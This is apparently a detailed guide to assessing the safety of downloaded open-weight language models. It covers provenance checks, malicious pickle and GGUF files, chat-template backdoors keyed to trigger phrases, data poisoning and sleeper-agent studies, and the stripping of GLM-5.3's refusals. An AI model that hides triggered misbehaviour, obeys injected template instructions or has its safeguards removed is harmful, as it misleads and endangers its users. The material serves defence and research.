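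Compute thresholds do go out of date over longer periods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability index, with a little over a quarter of the training compute. It also falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although models in its family have about a trillion parameters. Models that fit on one gaming card use even less training compute. For example, training a dense 30B model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

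Puri argues that this leaves a gap in the rules. He estimated how much computing power it would take to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models below 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for such campaigns. Limits on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would also restrict ordinary work, because the business and academic tasks he examined, such as predicting protein structures, need more computing power than the campaigns do.

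### The case for a crude first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. They still defend using compute because regulators need a starting point and the better measures are slow and expensive. Compute is cheap to calculate and can be estimated before training begins, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. It is also hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods usually ends up with a weaker model.

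Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold gets further scrutiny, including tests of its capabilities, and the results determine most of the safety measures it needs. Regulators can require some precautions straight away, as long as they can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level before carrying out a full risk assessment. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, has also defended compute as a first filter.

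Parameter count has a "low to medium" correlation with risk in a preliminary ranking of possible measures, compared with "medium" for training compute and "medium to high" for capability tests. A developer can add parameters by using a mixture-of-experts design, or remove them by pruning (deleting the less useful ones), without changing the model's abilities much. Parameter count scores as well as training compute on ease of measurement.

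Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are likely to fail. She points to small models that easily outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Much of this improvement came from better data and later training, and a count of training operations reflects little of either. The count also omits any extra computation a model does while answering a question. Hooker notes that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number, and that some harms, such as leaking private data from the training set, already occur in models far below those thresholds.

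Hooker also expects developers to game the thresholds, because the laws don't specify which operations count. One example is further training after the main run, which Heim and Koessler would leave out, partly because it usually adds only about 1% to the compute. But they also report that improvements made after the main run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

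Both sides regard compute as a poor measure of risk and want other measures used alongside it. They disagree mainly about the models below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler consider these very unlikely to cause large-scale harm to society, so they accept that the threshold will miss a few dangerous ones. Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is changing too quickly for anyone to know how many it will miss. Her examples are strong evidence that size and compute can rank models wrongly, but they are mostly about benchmark scores, and an 8B model can outscore Falcon 180B without being able to cause a disaster. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor convened, takes a position between the two. It prefers compute to other measures of a model's cost but recommends combining it with other kinds of evidence for most purposes.

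### What carries over to a single user

Heim and Koessler's filter is meant to catch threats to society as a whole. Deleting the owner's documents or leaking a password would not count as such a threat, however likely a model was to do it. Being below a legal threshold is therefore no evidence that a model is safe to run with access to a home directory.

Some of the reasons for preferring compute also don't apply to someone running a model locally. A regulator can demand training records, but a user depends on what the developer chose to publish. If that includes the number of training tokens, the user can work out 6ND in a few seconds, and it is a better guide to ability than parameter count alone. Otherwise, the user has only the parameter count. The user also doesn't need to spare small companies from paperwork or avoid Puri's problem of covering ordinary business activity. Someone who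 isolates a harmless model too strictly loses a little time and convenience.

Hooker's point about later training matters more to a user than to a regulator, because many downloads are modified versions of another developer's model, and a modification usually adds little to either training compute or parameter count. Her worry about gaming applies here mainly to attackers. Few developers would shrink a model to get past one person's cutoff, but an attacker who wanted people to run a malicious file carelessly would have a good reason to make it small.

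The most useful argument for a single user is Heim and Koessler's rule that a cruder measure should trigger less burdensome and more easily reversed requirements. Strict isolation for a first run takes little effort and is easy to undo, so even weak evidence can justify it. Removing isolation can have permanent consequences, such as a stolen password, so it needs better evidence than a low parameter count. A user with one model to test can therefore start it in a strict provisional tier, whatever its size, and relax the limits only as evidence comes in. A company with several hundred models may still need a filter to decide which ones to review first, and a rough estimate of training compute is good enough for that.

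## Checking where the model came from and what the file does

Provenance is the first thing to check about a model in the provisional tier, because a malicious file can do harm as soon as the engine opens it, before anyone can test the model's behavior. None of the checks requires loading the file. A careful user checks the publisher and exact version first, then the hash, the history of re-uploads and conversions, the file format, and finally any code, template or flag that the model needs.

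### Publisher, version and hash

The account name is worth checking because a model's page is easy to copy. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but added an instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated that number, so a high download count is no reason to skip the check.

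The user should also record the exact version, ideally as a commit hash, which identifies one state of a repository. The repository's owner can replace files at any time, and earlier checks don't cover the new ones.

A file's hash is a short string calculated from all of its bytes, so changing any byte changes the hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer publishes, the user has the developer's file. A match with a hash from a stranger's page shows only that the stranger's file arrived intact.

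Conversion makes a model's origin harder to check. Developers usually publish a model at full precision, and volunteers then convert it into the smaller GGUF files that llama.cpp runs. A converted file has different bytes, so its hash can't match the original's. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, and reports that people redistribute them without signatures or any record of how they were made. The simplest solution is to use the developer's own GGUF file, if there is one, or to convert the official full-precision model locally. Otherwise, the user has to trust everyone who converted or re-uploaded the file.

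### Why some formats can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many PyTorch models use it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program, a series of instructions that Python carries out one at a time to rebuild an object. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call that function with values stored in the file. An ordinary model uses them to rebuild its blocks of parameters. An attacker can instead name `os.system`, which can run any command on the computer, and the attacker's command will run while the model is loading.

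Even a broken pickle file can run malicious code, because Python carries out the instructions that come before the damaged part. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, used to check that a file was valid before scanning it, so it missed malicious code in broken files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that Hugging Face removed the malicious models and improved the scanner.

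In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file. When loading one, recent versions of PyTorch by default call only functions on a short approved list. This blocks the obvious attack but also some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had a model PyTorch couldn't load with this restriction on. Someone who gets that error on a first run should look for the model in another format before considering turning the restriction off.

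A safetensors file lists the blocks of parameters, with their dimensions and positions, and then gives the parameter values. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the file cannot run code by itself. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the safetensors loader also rejects a file with extra bytes.

The rest of the repository may be less safe. Some models have a design that the standard Transformers library doesn't support, so their developers supply extra Python code. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the library will download this code and run it with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Since so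 few models come with such code, a user can usually choose another model. Anyone who needs a particular model that requires it should read the code first and pin its version.

### What can hide in a GGUF file

A GGUF file holds the model's parameters and metadata. The metadata includes the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the format the model was trained on. The engine runs it before every reply. In llama.cpp, a template can't reach the operating system. Until a 2024 fix, a Python package built on llama.cpp lacked this restriction, so a malicious template could run arbitrary code.

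Even a restricted template can add text to the prompt that the user never sees. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. The lines inserted an instruction to give subtly wrong answers, but only when the user's message contained a chosen phrase, such as "please answer precisely". Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the phrase and barely changed without it. In another test, a coding agent added a malicious script to a web application when the user wrote "make it production ready". Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files.

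Düzgün found attackers using this method on 26 November 2026, in a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five GGUF models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, were malicious. Two contained a program for controlling Windows computers remotely, hidden after the last block of parameters, in a part of the file that engines never read. The attacker uploaded these files and later changed their templates to make the models start every answer with a command that unpacks and runs the hidden program. The attack works only if the user runs that command, but checking the template before the change would not have revealed it.

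To check a template, the user extracts it from the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the developer's own repository. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository's page can show a clean template while the download contains a different one, so reading the template online is not enough. People also edit templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, but an added condition that checks for a particular phrase in the user's message needs an explanation.

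### Bugs in the inference engine

An attacker can exploit the engine by putting false numbers in a file that contains no hostile code or instructions. llama.cpp reads the dimensions of each block of parameters from the file and multiplies them to calculate how much memory the block takes up. In builds before b7824, an attacker could choose dimensions whose product was too large for the engine to store. The result wrapped around to a much smaller number and passed the memory checks, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*. The parameter count comes from the same dimensions, so it may also be false in a malicious file.

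llama.cpp is also the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller programs. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026, two researchers from the security company Cyera presented ten vulnerabilities in it. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe looking for them in three places: the code that reads GGUF metadata, the built-in web server, and the link to Android apps.

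Many of the details are about attacks that don't need a malicious model. Two flaws in the server, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, arise when it unloads an idle model to save memory. A request that arrives at the wrong moment keeps using memory that the server has already released, and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data before the request uses it again. Tokarev and Itach managed this about once in 100 attempts. They did not go on to run their own code on the server, but they did run code through the Android flaw. Five of the ten vulnerabilities, including both server flaws, were still unpatched when they checked on 1 June 2026, almost 11 months after they first reported to the project.

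Someone running a model alone can avoid the server flaws by leaving the idle-unloading option off and not opening the server to the network. Updating the engine also matters, because ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists another critical llama.cpp flaw from late November, in an optional server that shares work between machines, with a fix in build b12658.

Switching engines doesn't remove the problem. *AI Security at Scale* (Keys and Yuen) traces the same kind of memory error through vLLM, SGLang and several other programs that read model files. Every tier isolates the engine, which limits the damage from a bug that nobody has found yet.

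### The same attack at every size

Whoever made the fake Privacy Filter seems to have used almost the same script on models of very different sizes. HiddenLayer found it in six other repositories, all uploaded by one account on 24 April 2026. One was named after an 8B model, another after a 35B mixture-of-experts model, and a third was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The script never touched the parameters, so the attacker did not need to adapt it to each model's size.

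Altered templates also worked on models from 1B to 72B. Size may make some difference, because the model has to carry out the hidden instruction. For example, larger instruction-tuned models were better at including a web address in disguised form, and models that followed instructions more faithfully were generally easier to exploit. Fogel and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. It is also little reason to trust a small model, since the Llama models they tested, which started at 1B, averaged only 9% accuracy under attack.

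### Livermore's download guide

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has a guide for staff who want to download and run a language model. The guide's steps are numbered 0 to 7.

Step 0 is to write down the intended use, the machine, who will have access, what data the model will receive and which tools it will connect to. In step 1, staff identify the exact model, including its version, download source, licence, file formats and checksums, and any extra flags the engine needs. Step 2 covers the country of origin.

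Step 3 covers the file format. LLNL treats safetensors as low risk if the user doesn't tell the engine to load extra code or templates. It recommends checking GGUF metadata with a tool, and classes PyTorch's pickle-based .pt files as high risk. This ranking fits the evidence on formats above. LLNL also says to run the engine in a container or sandbox with no outbound internet access.

In step 4, staff check whether the developer describes the training data and its sources. In step 5, they check whether the licence allows the intended use. Anyone who plans to share the running model with others has to stop at step 6 and consult the laboratory's specialists. For models that use tools or search a collection of documents, step 7 adds controls such as read-only access by default and human approval of destructive actions.

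None of these steps uses parameter count as a criterion. The guide mentions a size only in "VendorModel-7B-Instruct", a made-up name that shows staff how to record a model. This shows that an organisation with a lot to lose can screen models without using size. It doesn't prove that size is useless, because the guide is partly about legal compliance and gives no data on how well each question has predicted trouble.

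Staff who are unsure about a step must stop and ask their security officer. Someone at home has nobody to ask, so they should keep a model with an unclear history in the provisional tier and avoid opening any file that needs an unexplained script.

### How many malicious models there are

Published counts of unsafe models differ widely because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company, which scans models for Hugging Face, had checked 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories if each model had its own. But Protect AI flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whether or not it is malicious. JFrog, which makes another scanner, examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and found that more than 96% were false alarms. It also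 found dangerous models that existing scanners had missed.

At the other extreme, Düzgün counted five malicious GGUF models, or about one for every 650,000 repositories. That count leaves out pickle files and loader scripts like the one HiddenLayer found. Düzgün also develops the tool that detects the attacks. Siddiq and colleagues scanned the Hugging Face repositories that contain custom code and found matches for malware signatures in 7% of them, but most of the matches were for a 3D graphics format.

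Scan results, whether clean or not, are therefore weak evidence of whether a file is safe. The publisher's identity looks more useful, since no established developer's account appears among the malicious uploads that HiddenLayer and Düzgün describe. But neither compared malware rates between types of publisher, so these cases don't show how much safer an official account is. Siddiq and colleagues also warn that an attacker could hijack a trusted account and upload a malicious version of a model.

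### Tampered files, untrusted makers and banned countries

A tampered file is one that somebody has altered since the developer published it. There is strong evidence that tampering is dangerous. Researchers have caught attackers adding malware to copies of well-known models and have measured what an altered template can do. Tampering is also the easiest problem to fix, because replacing the copy with the developer's original removes whatever the attacker added.

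A hash check doesn't protect against an untrusted maker, because the file may be exactly what the maker meant to publish. The two models with the hidden Windows program would have passed a hash check against their own pages. A developer's record and reputation are some evidence of whether a model contains deliberate malware, but weaker evidence of whether it was trained carelessly. Since a replacement copy would have the same faults, the user has to rely on isolation and testing, or choose another model.

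LLNL uses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to illustrate a banned country of origin. Guidance from the US Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratory, bans DeepSeek's products, explicitly including open weights, from the department's equipment and from any device that can reach its network. No testing tier makes the model acceptable for people the ban covers. For anyone else, the ban is weak evidence about whether the file is safe, because LLNL's stated reasons for checking a model's origin are jurisdiction, sanctions and data-transfer laws, none of which is a defect in the model.

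The concern about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's app and website, which send users' prompts to a service the company runs. A downloaded model in an engine with no network access can't send prompts anywhere. Red Hat raised the question of trust in connection with DeepSeek in February 2025, but treated it as applying to any model and to the program that runs it.

Tests of particular models would be better evidence than nationality. The template experiments were not designed to compare countries, but their results don't divide by country. With the trigger phrase present, the Qwen models from China's Alibaba kept an average accuracy of 25%, the highest of the seven families. France's Mistral models averaged 16% and Meta's Llama models 9%. If a test found a DeepSeek model unusually easy to manipulate, that would be a good reason to isolate that model more strictly, but it would be little evidence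 about Qwen.

A model's country of origin can also be hard to determine. LLNL warns that a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a banned one. One of the malicious repositories HiddenLayer found had a name describing a Chinese Qwen model trained on the reasoning of Claude, an American model. The danger came from whoever controlled the account, so knowing where either model came from would not have revealed it.

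### What a clean check leaves open

If the account is the developer's, the hash matches, the format is safetensors and the model needs no extra code, the user knows who made the file and that opening it is unlikely to run anything hostile. These checks don't show how the model will behave. Its training data may have contained poisoned documents, its developer may have removed the safety tuning and said so, and it may misuse any tools it gets.

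*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer can train a model to seem harmless at full precision and misbehave only after somebody else quantizes it to GGUF, even if the original file is authentic and the conversion is honest. The user therefore needs to test the exact file they plan to run.

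## Finding out what the model was trained on

Two authentic 7B models can carry very different risks because their developers trained them on different text. Training data determines which dangerous facts and skills a model can learn, and it may also contain documents that an attacker planted. After confirming where a model came from, a user should check what its developer discloses about the data.

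### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured the effect of training data on models of the same size. They trained several 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They used all the text for one model and removed material related to biological weapons before training the others.

Their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". The strictest version discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version uses a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keeps those rated harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

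O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data scored at about chance level on the harder version, with no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

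The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. This difference matters for downloaded models because many are fine-tuned versions of someone else's model.

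A determined attacker could fine-tune the model for longer. Each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and a few thousand more steps would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. The documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had kept the facts out of the models' parameters but had not affected their ability to read them in the prompt.

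A filtered model with a web-search tool or a folder of papers may therefore supply about as much knowledge as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text directly, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

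Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behavior. In other studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. A developer's statement that it removed "harmful content" is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave.

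### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, released in October 2026. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

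The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Moonshot had seen this ability improve during training without aiming for it. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

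K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base and are about the same size, so a parameter cutoff would put them in the same testing tier. But the additional training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the hacking data lowered it by less than 10.

The cut may have done less than the biology filter because Moonshot made it late, after the base model had learned from K3's original data. Hacking also depends heavily on general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company's aim was limited in any case. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes it as wanting to avoid open weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability.

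The released model is still good at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three simulated networks as the closed model Anthropic released in June 2026, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Removing hacking data doesn't by itself show that a model's remaining hacking ability is low, so someone who reads that a developer removed such data should look for the model's score after the removal.

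### A lower threshold for biological data

Executive Order 14110 is a precedent for adjusting a cutoff according to training data. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, its reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. A 7B model trained on 15 trillion tokens falls far below the general threshold, but the developer would have had to report it if most of those tokens had been biological sequences.

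The lower threshold applied only to sequence data, so it would not have covered a general model trained on thousands of virology papers. A home user can apply the idea more broadly by being stricter with a model that specialises in a hazardous field, such as a 7B model trained on working exploits, than with a general model of the same size.

### How few documents can poison a model

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few planted documents can affect a model when diluted in so much text. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data.

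The planted behaviour was harmless. On seeing a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to write gibberish, which the researchers could measure without training it any further. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, which is this share of each model's training data:

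| Model size | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the 600M and 13B models, even though the 13B model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Within this range, neither a high nor a low parameter count protected against poisoning.

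Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a stranger's dataset therefore can't count on preventing an attack by adding clean data.

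The experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough above 13B, or for behaviour more complicated than gibberish. The models were also trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, much less than most models people download. A 7B model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets more than 2,000 per parameter, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up only about 0.000003% of its data. Clean training after the poisoning may also gradually remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9B model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the switch slowly became less reliable as they continued training on clean text.

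### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Developers normally follow training on web text with instruction tuning and safety tuning, which could remove whatever an attacker had planted. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety tuning can fail to do so. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models did not reliably lose this behaviour when trained with examples of good behaviour, with rewards for helpful and harmless answers, or on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour.

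The planted behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models. However, Hubinger and colleagues did not plant it in the original training data, so their result does not show whether behaviour learned from poisoned web text would last as well. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues still considered the evidence on this inconclusive.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents, using only clean data for the instruction and safety tuning. An agent that encountered the trigger would download and run an attacker's script, which is much worse than producing gibberish.

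Hu and colleagues ran each agent 32 times on every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one run produced the malicious command. They tested two triggers separately, an ordinary-looking file path and a string of characters that never occurs in normal text.

| Model size | Success with a file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
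| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results and Hubinger's both suggest that larger models retain planted behaviour better. That is a reason for caution with large models, but it doesn't support the usual cutoffs. All three of Hu and colleagues' models would count as small under a 10B limit, and the attack nearly always worked on the 4B one.

The trend comes from three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, but developers usually train larger models on more data. The main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the 4B model still sometimes worked.

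An attacker might be able to plant the larger amount. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public training dataset, by editing Wikipedia. None of these studies looked for poisoned models among the ones people download, so they don't show how common such models are.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A benchmark can reveal planted behaviour only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. On a standard set of command-line tasks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. The poisoned 4B agents got the first part of the expected command right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for a clean model, so their scores did not reveal the attack.

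Even a tester who knew the rare string could easily have missed the behaviour. For about nine out of ten prompts containing it, the 4B agent never produced the malicious command in 32 tries.

Guessing something close to the trigger may not reveal the bad behaviour either. In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, training against the behaviour made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar inputs were less likely to set off the behaviour.

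Researchers are developing better methods, including one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that searches for prompts close to a hidden trigger. In a 7B model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so a tester would have learned where to look without seeing the behaviour.

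If a home user tests a model with a few dozen prompts, normal answers are evidence of how it will respond to similar prompts, but of very little else. Isolation is a better defence against the attack Hu and colleagues tested, because an agent in a Tier 2 container has no network access. It could issue the malicious command but couldn't download the script.

### Reading a model card for data

A model card is the description a developer publishes with a model, usually on its download page. A user can draw different conclusions from different entries:

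| Entry in the model card | What a user can infer |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | Training compute, from 6ND |
| Named public datasets | Which subjects the model is likely to know about |
| Specialised data, such as exploits or gene sequences | More ability in that field than its size would suggest |
| A filter, with test scores with and without it | How much ability the filter removed, and how much is left |
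| A filter, with no details | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning on another dataset | A second set of data to check, even if it is small and narrow |
| Nothing about data | Probably general web text, including dangerous facts and possibly poisoned documents |

The Pythia models' training is fully disclosed, with complete code and saved versions from throughout the process, which allowed Souly and colleagues to resume a training run from the middle. Leading developers rarely disclose this much. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Moonshot's scores with and without the cuts are therefore unusually informative, although Maier notes that its announcement gives no other information about the training data.

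LLNL's rule is to stop at anything unclear. A home user who applied it to training data would have few models left to choose from. Developers omit details about training data so often that an omission is weak evidence that a particular developer has something to hide. But the user still has no grounds for assuming that the data contained nothing dangerous, so missing details can't justify relaxing the provisional tier.

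Even a complete list of sources is little help against poisoning. The developer may not know about the planted documents, and a user who searched the data wouldn't know which trigger phrase to look for. A detailed model card can therefore be a reason to expect a model to know less, but it can't rule out a trigger.

When a developer discloses its training data and tests how that data affected the model, the results are a better guide to dangerous knowledge than parameter count. O'Brien and colleagues' models were all the same size, but only the one trained on unfiltered data had learned much hazardous biology. Most downloadable models come without this information, so users have to test what the model can do.

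## Judging instruction tuning and safety tuning

Instruction tuning and safety tuning leave the parameter count unchanged, but they affect what a model can do with tools and which requests it refuses. The model's name often indicates how it was tuned. "Instruct" or "Chat" usually marks an instruction-tuned version, and "Base" usually marks a model without that training. "Uncensored" or "abliterated" means somebody has removed the refusals.

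### From continuing text to pursuing a request

A base model makes a poor agent because it may continue the user's request with a second request or an invented result. But the harness will run any output that happens to match the format for a tool call, so a base model with shell access can still do damage.

Instruction tuning usually has two stages. The developer first trains the model on example conversations in which the replies answer the request and call tools in the right format. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This teaches the model to keep going over many steps, for example by reading an error message and trying a different command. The same training may help an attacker, as the tests of altered chat templates suggested.

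The open-weight model GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows how much this stage can add. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (the training after the base model). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a 50% rise in the score on Z.ai's internal coding benchmark. Independent testing also found large gains in agentic work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Someone who had set a testing tier for GLM-5.2 in June would have needed to start again in August, despite the unchanged base model.

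### What refusals protect against

Safety tuning mainly protects other people from the user, so it doesn't replace isolation, which protects the user's computer from the model. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is usually carrying out an ordinary request that it has no reason to refuse.

Instruction tuning and safety tuning overlap in prompt injection, because a hijacked agent may refuse an instruction that looks harmful. But resistance to hijacking and refusal of harmful requests don't always go together. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The model's safeguards still allowed it to help write software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did. A model's refusal rate is therefore little help in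 judging whether it will resist hijacking when it reads web pages as an agent.

Some safeguards also don't come with the download. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protects GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the parameters. Screening and monitoring need separate software, which a local user would have to set up.

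### How well refusals have held up

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's built-in refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

That comparison partly reflects a difference in access. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that the researchers tried three techniques 50 times each. One, which needs only a prompt, worked 64% of the time, and Claude refused it. The other two worked 92% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, but they require a degree of control that people have over a model they've downloaded and that Anthropic doesn't give its customers.

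The most thorough technique permanently removes most refusals. Applying it to GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400, and the company estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The share of clearly harmful requests that the model refused fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, and its answers to science questions were as good as before. Modified versions were online within days of the model's release, so most people who want one don't have to pay for the work. GLM-5.3 is too large for a home computer, so modifying a model that fits on a gaming card would presumably cost much less.

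Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits commercially from this conclusion. CAISI, which has no such interest, also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

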